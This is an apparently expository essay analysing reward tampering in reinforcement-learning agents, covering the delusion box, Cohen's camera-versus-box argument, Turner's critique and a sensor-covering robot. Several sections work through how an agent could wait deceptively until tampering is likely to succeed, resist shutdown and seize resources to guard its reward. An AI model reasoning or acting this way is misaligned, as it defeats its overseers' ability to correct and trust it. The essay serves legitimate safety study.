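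The same kind of comparison applies to the boat that circled for bonus points. According to OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*, the game gave no direct reward for progress around the course, only for hitting targets along the way. DeepMind (2020) explains that such extra rewards can change the optimal policy unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward is positive for each rise in some fixed measure of progress and negative for each fall, after discounting, so going round in circles brings no net gain.

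If the task already gives the maximum reward, r equals M and the condition becomes $\gamma^d > 1$, which is never true. Immediate tampering only ties with the task. However, a slightly lower r can make tampering the better choice. If the agent fails at the task 2% of the time and earns nothing when it does, r is 0.98, and at γ = 0.999 up to 20 steps of preparation are worthwhile. The risk of shutdown can also favour tampering, even when r equals M. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance per step of being shut down by its operators until it completes tampering that prevents this. At γ = 0.99, the agent would gain by preparing for up to 34 steps without reward, even though its reward per step would never rise.

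An agent may be able to both tamper and do the task, though the comparison so far has treated them as alternatives. The standard agent in the rocks-and-diamonds game flips a switch and then carries on moving objects. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) calculates the best plan for an agent that can see the whole of a small maze and can tamper with its reward. In one setting the agent tampers once, at the start, and reaches the goal in 12 steps. In another it tampers twice and takes 13 steps. Tampering adds only 0.012 to the return in the first setting and 0.048 in the second, and penalties of 0.0114 and 0.035 per use, respectively, are enough to stop it.

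These gains are small because the agent collects the task's reward whether or not it tampers. Because tampering doesn't reduce that reward, any gain is enough to make tampering the better choice for the agent. Someone who checks only whether the agent reached the goal will see nothing wrong.

After tampering, the agent's incentive to do the task depends largely on whether the task still affects its reward. If every action gives the same reward, as in AIXIjs once the agent has modified itself, doing the task doesn't change the return. The agent might then do anything, unless some actions would help it keep the new reward.

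### An early attempt: the Snake study

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to derive a condition of this sort and test it on a learning agent. They used Snake, a game in which a constantly moving snake eats seeds and dies if it runs into a wall or itself. A healthy seed gives a reward of $r_c$ and lengthens the snake by one cell. They added a "drug" seed that gives k times as much reward and lengthens the snake by u cells, which makes the rest of the game harder.

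They compare the value of eating a drug with the value of eating a healthy seed:

$$Q_{\text{drug}} = k r_c + \gamma V_{\text{drug}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q_{\text{healthy}} = r_c + \gamma V_{\text{healthy}}$$

where the two V terms are the values of the states that follow. They call the agent addicted if it prefers the drug even though $V_{\text{drug}}$ is lower than $V_{\text{healthy}}$. This happens when the immediate gain is greater than the discounted loss of future value:

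$$(k-1)\,r_c > \gamma\,(V_{\text{healthy}} - V_{\text{drug}})$$

The loss can't be larger than $V_{\text{healthy}}$ itself. On an n × n board with a snake that starts at length $L_0$, the agent can eat at most $n^2 - L_0$ healthy seeds before the snake fills the board, so $V_{\text{healthy}}$ is at most $r_c(n^2 - L_0)$. Substituting this gives their sufficient condition:

$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma} > n^2 - L_0$$

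In addition, k must be less than u, so that a snake scores less in total by filling the board with drugs than by filling it with healthy seeds.

The experiments used an 8 × 8 board and a starting length of 4, so the right-hand side of the condition is 64 − 4 = 60. The discount factor γ was 0.9 and $r_c$ was 20. The agent used tabular Q-learning, with all estimates starting at zero.

| Setting | Drug pays | Drug adds | (k − 1)/γ | Needed |
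|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 0 cells | −1.1 | More than 60 |
| k = 1.5 | 1.5 seeds | 4 cells | 0.6 | More than 60 |
| k = 6 | 6 seeds | 8 cells | 5.6 | More than 60 |

Behzadan and colleagues state that k = 6 meets both of their conditions, but it meets only the one on u and misses the main one by a factor of more than ten. Meeting the main condition would require k to be above 55, and u would then have to be larger still. One bite of such a drug would nearly fill the 60 free cells, so the game would be almost over if both conditions were met.

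The condition is so demanding because it uses an undiscounted score as the upper bound on a discounted value. At γ = 0.9, a healthy seed on every step would be worth only about 10 seeds. If healthy seeds came five steps apart, the stream would be worth about 1.6 seeds, and any k above about 2.4 would be enough to favour the drug. An agent with k = 6 could therefore have good reason to eat the drug without meeting the published condition.

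Behzadan and colleagues trained the agent 20 times in each setting, for up to 22,000 iterations, and ran 100 tests. The baseline agent scored much higher than the other two, whose scores became fairly stable. Both ate slightly more drugs than healthy seeds, though the difference wasn't significant, and the amounts were similar at k = 1.5 and k = 6. The researchers suggest that these agents got stuck in a mediocre policy and that more exploration might have got them out of it.

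No setting met the condition, so the experiment doesn't test it. The lower scores also don't prove that the agent preferred drugs. A snake that grows by four or eight cells at a time is harder to steer, so an agent that ate drugs only because they were in its way would also score worse.

A related weakness is that the study's account of addiction draws on a model that does not fit its Snake game. In that model, by the neuroscientist A. David Redish, a drug produces an error signal that learning can never cancel out, so the estimated value of taking the drug keeps rising. The drug in the Snake game gives an ordinary reward, which Q-learning can learn to predict correctly. If an agent with γ = 0.9 then prefers six seeds now to a longer game, it has correctly learned to maximise discounted return, while the researchers judge it by the undiscounted total.

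Eating the drug seed also probably does not count as tampering because, as in the boat race, the program gives exactly the rewards the designers specified. Everitt and colleagues list hedonic drugs in humans as an example of wireheading, but those drugs act directly on the brain's reward system. A closer equivalent in Snake would be a seed that altered the scoring program, for example by doubling every later reward. The study is about an agent that gives up future reward for a quick gain under a fixed reward function. The inequality between immediate gain and discounted loss applies to tampering as well, but the experiment gives no evidence that an agent would tamper.

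## When the agent is unsure whether tampering will work

An agent that has never tampered can only estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed. When it compares tampering with the task, it weights the return after a successful attempt by its estimated probability of success, and the return after a failed one by its estimated probability of failure.

Take the earlier example, in which the task pays r = 0.8 per step and successful tampering pays M = 1. Suppose that an attempt takes one step without reward and works with probability q, and that after a failure the agent simply goes back to the task. Trying then has the higher expected return if

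$$\gamma\,\frac{qM+(1-q)r}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r}{1-\gamma} \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{r}{M-r}$$

If the operators instead permanently switch the agent off after a failed attempt, q must exceed r/(γM). The table shows how sure the agent has to be in each case.

| γ | Failure costs one step | Failure means permanent shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44% | 89% |
| 0.99 | 4% | 81% |
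| 0.999 | 0.4% | 80% |

A patient agent will attempt tampering even when it is very unlikely to work, if a failed attempt loses only one step. If failure means shutdown, the agent needs to be at least 80% sure of success, and patience makes little difference. In both cases q is the agent's own estimate of the chance of success, so an overconfident agent will make attempts that fail.

### The delusion box

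In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) worked out how sure an idealised agent would have to be that tampering will work before choosing it. They modelled the agent on AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts by giving every computable environment some probability, with exponentially more for those that a shorter program can describe. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across the environments that fit its experience so far. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under those starting probabilities. However, no computer can run AIXI.

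Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between the agent and the world to represent any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before they arrive. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, a move in the world and a program for the box to run. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The reward is a number from 0 to 1 that arrives with the rest of the agent's input, so the agent can program the box to replace only that number with 1 and still observe the world accurately.

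The agent is unsure whether its world contains such a box. It assigns probability P to there being one, and r̄ is the average reward it expects if there is a box and the agent doesn't use it.

- If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. This is worth at least P per step.
- If the agent doesn't try, it gets r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. This is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P) per step.

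Using the box is therefore certain to be the better choice once

$$P > P\bar r + (1-P) \qquad\text{or}\qquad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is 0.67 for r̄ = 0.5 and 0.83 for r̄ = 0.8. It approaches 1 as r̄ approaches 1, because an agent that already expects a perfect score has nothing to gain from tampering. Discounting would multiply both sides by 1/(1 − γ), so the threshold does not depend on γ.

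Ring and Orseau say that the agent will use the box *no later than* this point, and it would probably start much earlier. If there is no box, the calculation assigns zero reward to trying to use one and the maximum reward to not trying. Both assumptions favour leaving the box alone, and neither is likely. An agent that expects 0.8 per step with a box present probably expects about the same without one. If it does, and a failed attempt earns x per step, the threshold becomes (r̄ − x)/(1 − x).

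| r̄ | Ring and Orseau's bound | Failed attempt earns nothing | Failed attempt earns 90% of r̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

If a failed attempt doesn't reduce the agent's reward, any chance of success above zero is enough to make tampering worth trying. That could easily happen in this model, since the agent can send the box a program and make its usual move in the same step.

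The weak point of the result is P. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P to rise as high as the argument needs, but they don't show that it would explore that much.

### Agents that seek something other than reward

Ring and Orseau also gave the box to three agents with the same design but a different measure of success.

The goal-seeking agent earns a reward of 1 once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that reward. If it can fake the right observations in k steps and would need l steps to reach the goal honestly, it uses the box once P exceeds $2^{k-l}$. With k = 3 and l = 10, the threshold is below 1%, largely because the discount is so steep that saving seven steps makes the reward 128 times as valuable. For a milder discount factor γ, the threshold is $\gamma^{\,l-k}$, which is 93% at γ = 0.99. So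 when tampering is the faster way to get a one-time reward, a more impatient agent will try it at a lower probability of success.

The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input. It makes fewer mistakes learning that the box exists than learning every detail of a complicated world. Once it believes the box exists, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence and stops receiving observations it might get wrong. Both of these agents blind themselves because they have to replace what they see of the world. Ring and Orseau find them closer to human drug users than the reward-seeking agent is, since that agent keeps its ability to reason and take in information.

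The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. The box doesn't help with this, because its output can't teach the agent anything about the world outside the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent won't use the box consistently. They argue this only for a version that already knows how its environment works, but they expect a learning version to behave similarly. They also suggest that the design may be the best suited to a general artificial intelligence. Its drawback is that the agent's measure of success doesn't include any task a designer might set, such as cleaning a room.

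### When the agent can die

If nothing can harm an agent, it loses nothing by using a delusion box. Ring and Orseau then put the agent's code inside the world, where the environment can read and overwrite it. An agent whose code changes may stop pursuing its old aim, and in that sense it can die.

They compare the reward-seeking agent with a survival agent, which earns 1 on every step that its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In the case they analyse, the environment can replace the agent's code only with a "simpleton" that always makes the same move and has the box output a reward of 0. An optimal reward-seeker sets the box to output 1, so it earns 1 while its code is intact and 0 while the simpleton is running. The survival agent earns the same rewards, so the two behave identically.

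This result depends largely on the choice of simpleton. If the replacement code also left the box set to 1, the reward would continue after the agent was replaced, and the agent would have no reason to prevent the replacement. But most ways of breaking a machine would also end its reward, so this special case is a reasonable guide to the general one.

The other agents also want to survive. A goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. A prediction-seeker needs information to avoid danger, but gathering it leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, but it must keep learning as well as survive.

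Ring and Orseau's survival argument covers an agent that already knows its environment. They expected a learning agent such as AIXI to behave the same way in the limit. But according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), some choices of starting probabilities prevent AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour, although better exploration can help. Ring and Orseau also show that if the environment deletes a survival agent's code for one step each time the agent takes a certain action, the agent eventually stops taking that action and would never find out if the danger had passed.

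AIXI is also an awkward model for an agent that can die, because the standard version is outside the world it acts on. In Ring and Orseau's version, an infinitely fast outside computer still runs the code. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state exactly how AIXI fails as a model of an agent inside its environment, and to prove that these failures occur.

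### The number on the box and the number in the camera

Ring and Orseau's agent is unsure whether it has a means of tampering. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that is unsure what its reward depends on.

In their example, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that truthfully reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designer can't have chosen a bad measure, because the box is right by definition. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect its reward, and two explanations fit that experience equally well:

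- The reward is the number on the box.
- The reward is the number the camera sees.

In Cohen's distal model, reward is the number on the box. In the proximal model, it is the number the camera sees. Both models fit past rewards equally well if nothing has come between the camera and the box. An agent that believes the distal model will try to improve the world, while one that believes the proximal model could get just as much reward by showing the camera a piece of paper with a 1 on it.

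The argument rests on six numbered assumptions, which Michael Cohen defends in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a human at coming up with hypotheses about how an unknown environment works.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
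3. It probably has no large built-in bias against the camera reading and in favour of the box reading.
4. Under either reading, an experiment to find out which is correct costs little.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out some achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with enough actions to choose from.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

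The first four are about whether the agent would come to care about what the camera sees rather than what the box shows, and the last two are about whether it could get what it wants.

### Testing the two readings, then securing the camera

The agent can test the two readings by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If its reward matches the paper, the box reading is false. The reward will always match, because the number reaches the agent through the camera. Cohen and his co-authors therefore write of the camera reading that "no observation can refute that". The agent doesn't know beforehand that the reward will match.

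Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on the agent's probability q for the camera reading. If the agent loses one step of reward by experimenting, the condition at the start of this section's table applies, and a q of 4% is enough at γ = 0.99. The agent could lose even less, because writing a 1 on the paper gives it full reward at once under the camera reading and changes nothing under the box reading.

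After the experiment, the agent gets the most reward by keeping the paper in place for as long as possible. People would object and switch it off, so it also needs to stop them. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen argues that the agent would go on to use all available resources to protect its reward, even from comets, because any small increase in the chance of keeping it raises the expected total.

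The size of that increase depends heavily on γ. Suppose more defences would cut the chance of losing everything from one in a million per step to one in ten million. At γ = 0.99, they would add about 0.009 of one step's full reward to the agent's expected discounted return. For the hourly process considered earlier, with γ at about 0.999998, they would add about 143,000 times one step's full reward. Even the smaller gain is enough reason for the agent to add defences if it gives up nothing by doing so, and an agent that already receives the maximum reward has no better use for its time.

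The interviewer suggested that the agent could more easily change its own code or the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen replied that people could still shut the agent down the next day, so it would have to secure the computer too. Rewriting its own code would also risk damaging its ability to act.

This gives the agent a reason to wait. Suppose that an attempt takes one unrewarded step and that failure means permanent shutdown. At γ = 0.99, an agent that rates its chances at 50% would expect a return of 49.5 from trying now and 80 from staying with the task. If it expects its chances to reach 99% in 50 steps, doing the task until then and tampering afterwards has an expected return of 90.9. For the first 50 steps, nobody could distinguish it from an agent that would never tamper. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also concludes, by qualitative argument, that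 an agent whose tampering would provoke a shutdown has to hold back until it has a workable plan to take over, and has a motive for deception in the meantime.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) reviewed arguments that agents like AIXI would seek power to control their reward. Not all AIXI researchers treat this as settled, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says only that it is arguable.

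### How well the assumptions hold up

Assumption 1 is plausible for the kind of work Cohen has in mind. To treat depressed patients better than a human therapist, for example, a program would need hypotheses about what is causing the depression. One objection is that an agent could form good hypotheses about the world without forming any about where its reward comes from, as a chess program can win by considering only chess. Cohen answers that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what earns points before it can play well. This shows that some agents must model their source of reward, though some researchers dispute that trained agents pursue reward at all.

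Cohen himself has designed an agent that is an exception to Assumption 2. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts, and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. Some such model will predict disaster for almost any drastic new plan, so the agent would leave the camera alone even if it thought the camera reading was quite likely.

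A second exception is an agent that has to stay close to what a human would do. A quantilizer, for example, chooses only from the better part of a person's likely actions. But a model of human behaviour always leaves some uncertainty, so in an unfamiliar situation it may assign a one-in-a-million probability to actions no person would take. An agent allowed to pick the best one-in-a-trillion outcome could then take any of those actions. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, examine the version of this method used for current language models and find that it can fail when the model of human behaviour is a Bayesian predictor.

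Assumption 3 is the most disputable part of the argument, and Cohen accepts that it fails for some agents. A chess program that has only ever seen chessboards would need a very elaborate theory to conclude that it is on Earth, inside a computer, and that its reward comes from a memory cell. The theory that reward comes from winning is far simpler, so the program would never consider the alternative worth testing.

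AIXI's starting probabilities can be used to illustrate how large the bias must be. Under them, each extra binary digit in the shortest description of a hypothesis halves its probability. Suppose the two readings are the only candidates, the camera reading takes b more digits to describe, and the agent gives up one step of reward to experiment. With r = 0.8 and M = 1, the agent would still experiment for b up to 4 at γ = 0.99, up to 7 at γ = 0.999, and up to 16 in the hourly process. If it gives up no reward by experimenting, no finite bias is enough. Real agents don't calculate probabilities this way, but the figures show that a bias strong enough for an impatient agent may be too weak for a patient one.

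Cohen gives several reasons to expect little bias in advanced agents. Useful work mostly happens in the real world, and an agent that already understands cameras and computers needs little more to describe the camera reading. Designers can sometimes turn a real problem into a small artificial one, as with AlphaTensor, a system that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. But Cohen expects advanced agents to be better than people at finding such problems, which would leave designers with little reason to confine an agent to one. Cohen also argues that an agent that dismissed the camera reading without evidence would probably be dogmatic about other things, and less capable as a result.

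This last argument is weaker than the others. A designer might bias the agent against one narrow class of hypotheses, those about its own reward channel, and leave it open-minded about everything else. Nobody has shown that this would make the agent less capable in general. Cohen's own estimates, which are meant to err on the optimistic side, give a 25% chance that Assumption 3 fails for at least 35% of the extremely advanced agents run by developers who aren't trying to avoid the problem, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90% of them.

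The interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested creating the bias by holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designer would need a signal for "doesn't count", such as a button. The hypothesis that reward is the number the camera sees would then become "the number the camera sees, unless somebody presses the button", which still fits all the data. The extra clause makes the hypothesis slightly harder to describe. Cohen thought that enough additions like this might make the agent ignore it, and said people should investigate whether this is a reasonable approach.

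Assumption 4 hides a further assumption, as Cohen's essay admits: an experiment has to be possible. An agent that stops receiving rewards, and knows it, can never find out which reading is correct. It would do best to maximise the weighted average

$$q\cdot(\text{number the camera sees}) + (1-q)\cdot(\text{number on the box})$$

Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so neither can greatly outweigh the other unless q is extreme. A powerful enough agent would put a 1 in front of the camera, guard it, and also devote vast resources to improving the world. The agent still tampers, but it also has a reason to do the task, though it can no longer learn from new rewards.

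Even when the agent can experiment, doing so may lose it a lot of return. Operators who see a robot holding paper in front of its camera may switch it off, and the agent would then need to be about 80% sure that tampering would work before it tried. An agent with a short horizon also gives up a larger share of its return for each step it spends on experiments. Cohen replies that only the experiment that loses the least return matters, so a critic would have to show that a brilliant agent couldn't find any test that goes unnoticed and loses little return. That is hard to show, but Cohen doesn't show that such a test exists either.

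Assumption 5 is that something can probably be done if no proof of its impossibility is conceivable. This is a large inference, but a sensible one for a designer who has to plan for the worst. Cohen accepts that physical barriers could support a proof of impossibility if they sealed the agent in with the person who rewards it.

Assumption 6 seems close to true by definition, since a more capable agent is one that wins more often. The practical objection is that people could have other advanced AI systems on their side. Cohen answers that if those systems also meet the first four assumptions, they would accept an offer from the strongest agent to secure maximum reward for all of them. But each system would have to estimate the chance that the strongest agent will keep its promise once in control. If the system expects a broken promise to end its own reward, it faces the same calculation as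 an agent that risks permanent shutdown. It should accept only if it is about 80% sure that the promise will be kept, and Cohen gives no reason why it would be that sure.

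## Whether a trained agent makes this comparison

The calculations so far describe an optimal agent, which has the correct value for every action from the start. A trained agent has only what it learned in training. To tamper whenever tampering gives a higher return, it must get information about the tampering reward, by experience or prediction, and that information must affect how it selects actions.

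A cleaning robot with discount factor γ = 0.9 receives a reward of 0.8 for each step it cleans. It can also cover the sensor that measures how clean the floors are, and then receive 1 per step for as long as the cover stays on. Putting the cover on and taking it off each take one step without reward. Cleaning forever has a discounted return of 8, while covering the sensor and leaving it covered has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. An optimal robot therefore covers the sensor, but whether a trained robot does depends on how it learns.

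### What a policy-gradient update responds to

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, runs the agent for an episode and then changes the policy's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient is the direction that makes the action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The return $G_t$ and the learning rate α set the size of the step in that direction. The sum contains only actions that the agent took.

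Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a task that gives a reward of 0.8 and tampering that gives a reward of 1, and initially tampers one time in a million. Its only parameter is the log-odds of tampering. The update raises the log-odds by almost exactly α each time it tampers and lowers them by 0.0000008α each time it does the task. If α is small, the agent tampers once on average in a million choices, so the expected total rise is α and the expected total fall is 0.8α.

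The average update therefore favours tampering. But there is a 37% chance that the agent never tampers in those million choices, in which case the log-odds of tampering only fall. If it initially tampers one time in a billion, that chance is 99.9%. Many versions of the algorithm first subtract an average return from $G_t$, which can stop this fall, but the agent still has no experience of tampering to learn from.

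### Turner's argument that reward need not be the goal

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training an agent with reward does not generally make it seek reward. In one example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that got the trash there, such as recognising trash and steering the arm. Later the robot learns that the button produces reward and could press it itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, because training has never strengthened any computation that aims at button presses.

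In November 2022 Turner corrected part of this account. Reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, but it doesn't always reinforce the computations that came before it, even in policy-gradient methods. The conclusion stays the same, because an agent that has never tried tampering has never received reward for it.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. An example is someone who would rather have the reward from eating pizza than eat the pizza. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent reward internally.

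This test differs from the comparison of returns because its second option gives no reward. Any agent that accurately maximises observed reward therefore passes, including one that would leave its sensor alone because cleaning already gives the maximum reward. An agent that fails the test might still tamper. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, remarks that the trash robot would probably want control of the button so that nobody could use it to change the robot's values.

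Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue genetic fitness. He also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, agents that pursue reward, the goal or red objects all do equally well.

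That reply works best when reward in training always matches performance on the task. In practice the two often differ, at least slightly. If a human rater overrates neat-looking work in one episode out of twenty, a policy that anticipates the rater's reaction gets more reward in those episodes than one that attends only to the task.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that reward-seeking has another advantage, because training may reinforce a single goal in more circumstances if it applies in every context. An agent trained on twenty kinds of task could use "find out what gets reward" in all of them but "clean the floor" in only one. Turner had already considered this possibility and argued that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do each rewarded activity. Neither side estimates the size of these effects, so the selection argument remains unsettled.

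Turner also expects an intelligent agent to protect the aims it already has. The trash robot could foresee that pressing the button would make it care about button presses and neglect the trash, and so decide not to press it. This works only if the robot acquires both the aim and the foresight before it first gets reward from the button. Turner therefore advises keeping the button out of the robot's reach until it can predict the effects of pressing it.

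He thinks generally intelligent agents will probably value reward somewhat, but not as their main motive. He accepts that AIXI is a reward maximiser, though he considers it irrelevant to practice. In a note added on 18 September 2023, he says the essay addresses "the model-free policy gradient setting", including REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

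Turner also hadn't analysed agents that start as pretrained language models. The trash robot had no computations about reward for the first updates to strengthen, but a pretrained model may have some before reinforcement learning begins, because its pretraining text discusses reward.

Part of the disagreement is about whether the training process or the trained agent optimises reward. Turner describes arguing with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had presented trained agents as reward maximisers in a talk. A commenter on the essay suggested that the two might be discussing different things, since training searches for a policy that gets high reward, but the policy it finds need not seek reward. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, agrees that it isn't true by definition that agents optimise reward, but thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely.

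### Value estimates and exploration

A value-based agent makes the comparison correctly once its estimates are accurate. Policy improvement shows how it can get there from a policy that never tampers. Suppose the cleaning robot's policy is to clean, and to remove the cover if it ever finds one on the sensor. Cleaning is then worth 8, and having a covered sensor is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The robot now looks for any state in which a different first action would be better:

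- While cleaning, covering the sensor is worth 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48, which is less than 8, so the robot keeps cleaning.
- With the sensor already covered, waiting one step before removing the cover is worth 1 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 7.48. This is more than 7.2, so the robot now leaves the cover on.

Under the new policy, having a covered sensor is worth 10, so covering it is worth 9. In the second round, the robot therefore switches from cleaning to tampering. In a process with finitely many states and actions, repeating these rounds always leads to an optimal policy, as long as the values are accurate in every state.

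A robot that learns from experience may never get accurate values for the covered state, because it never goes there while its policy is to clean. Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to the optimal values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its updates shrink at a suitable rate. The proof also assumes a separate estimate for each state and action, whereas a neural network uses shared parameters to estimate them all.

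Turner argues that real agents don't come close to meeting the exploration condition. If they did, a learning algorithm could make someone cross the world for a drug, because the drug's high reward would eventually raise the value of every step of the journey. An agent that tried every action would also soon destroy itself.

The condition is hard to meet for long routes. If tampering takes ten particular actions in a row, and the agent takes each one 5% of the time, its chance of completing the route on any one attempt is about one in ten trillion. But an agent only has to find one route to learn to tamper, and covering a sensor may take a single action.

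### Policies that learn to look for reward

In October 2024, a LessWrong forum user asked for results showing which algorithms optimise reward, under the title *When is reward ever the optimization target*. The pseudonymous writer gwern answered that Turner's conclusion can fail even for policy-gradient methods, because they can train a policy that itself seeks reward.

The example uses two levers, one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no input, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter then swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left, and further training changes this only slowly. This network fits Turner's description.

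A recurrent network, which has a memory, behaves differently if it receives its past rewards as input. In effect, it has learned to estimate whether a swap has happened, so after a swap it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, without any change to its parameters.

Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and that the odds of a swap are initially 1 to 1,000. Each failure is four times as likely if the levers have been swapped, so it multiplies the odds by four. Five failures multiply them by 1,024, which makes a swap slightly more likely than not.

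To learn this, the network needs training in which the better lever sometimes changes. Training then strengthens a way of finding reward, which the network can apply to a new source of reward. gwern adds that if an extra input showed which lever gave more reward, the network would learn to use it and could switch levers without failing first. An agent with that skill might likewise follow a clue, such as a note in a file that gives the location of its score, to a tampering route it had never used. Whether it would generalise that far depends on how varied its training was.

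Conversely, a planner's decisions can sometimes be reduced to a rule that needs little computation and no planning, such as repeating the last action while recent rewards add up to more than some threshold and switching otherwise. Knowing which algorithm trained an agent therefore isn't enough to tell whether the agent looks for reward.

### Planners and the values they learn

Another answer to the LessWrong question gives AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example of an agent that optimises reward when it acts. At each step of its search, AlphaGo chooses the move with the highest sum of estimated value and exploration bonus. The estimates come from a learned value function and from simulated games scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

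AlphaGo can therefore choose a move it has never played because its search predicts a win. It can't plan to tamper, because its model of the game contains only legal moves. The same answer mentions best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and a separate reward model picks the one with the highest score. This can find responses that the reward model overrates, but it gains nothing by altering the reward model, since the altered version wouldn't do the scoring.

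Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist, argues that a capable planner will optimise reward if it chooses the action with the highest estimated sum of future rewards and estimates that sum well. People seem to be a counterexample, since most say they would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that simulates a maximally rewarding life. Herd thinks they estimate the reward poorly because they picture the suffering of the family left behind so vividly that it outweighs many predicted pleasures. On Turner's account, people refuse because they value their families, not the reward. Both explanations predict refusal, so refusal alone can't show which is right, and Herd acknowledges that his answer rests on theory.

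In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes describes how an actor-critic agent that makes complex plans need not optimise reward, even if it predicts the future well. The agent scores an imagined plan with its learned value function, and the real reward function plays no part until the agent has carried out the plan. Training pulls the value function towards the real rewards, but the two can still differ for plans unlike anything the agent has done. A first attempt at tampering is likely to be such a plan.

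Byrnes's example is someone who avoids a highly addictive drug for fear of addiction. The drug would score high on the brain's reward function, but it scores low on the person's learned values, which determine the choice. Some people even change their reward function to match their values, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

A robot that did the equivalent would be tampering to keep its present aims, and might observe less reward as a result. The comparison of returns would not predict this. A designer also could not rely on correcting the robot afterwards. Byrnes points out that the reward function normally updates the agent's values after each plan, but if the plan was to edit the reward function, that update comes too late.

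Byrnes doesn't expect the gap between values and reward to protect designers indefinitely. Further training tends to make the agent's motives fit the reward function so closely that the agent exploits the function's errors, and he counts wireheading as a special case of this.

### One planner before and after its first tampering reward

The cleaning robot can illustrate both stages. Suppose it looks one step ahead and scores each plan by

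$$\text{score} = \hat r + \gamma\, \hat V(s')$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward it predicts for the step and $\hat V(s')$ is the learned value of the state it expects to reach. It scores cleaning at 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8. It has never had a covered sensor, but it values that state at 7.2, as a state from which it would have to remove the cover and return to cleaning. Its score for covering the sensor is therefore 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48, although the true return is 9. The robot cleans.

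Then a cloth falls on the sensor and the robot receives a reward of 1. Its learning rule moves the value of the covered state halfway towards 1 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 7.48, raising it from 7.2 to 7.34. The robot now predicts another reward of 1 if it waits, so it scores waiting at 1 + 0.9 × 7.34 = 7.61, compared with 7.2 for removing the cloth. It leaves the cloth in place, and the value of the covered state keeps rising.

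| Steps with the sensor covered | Learned value of covered state | Score for covering the sensor | Score for cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.20 | 6.48 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 7.34 | 6.61 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 8.32 | 7.49 | 8.00 |
| 19 | 8.94 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

If somebody removes the cloth after 10 steps, the robot goes back to cleaning, but if they remove it after 19 steps, the robot covers the sensor again itself. A test before the accident would have shown a robot that prefers cleaning, so its designer would have had no warning of the change.

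The outcome depends heavily on the robot's initial value for the covered state. Suppose past experience of dirty floors had led it to value that state at 2. After the first reward the value would rise to 2.4, and the robot would score waiting at only 3.16. It would remove the cloth at once and never discover that leaving it there was worth 10.

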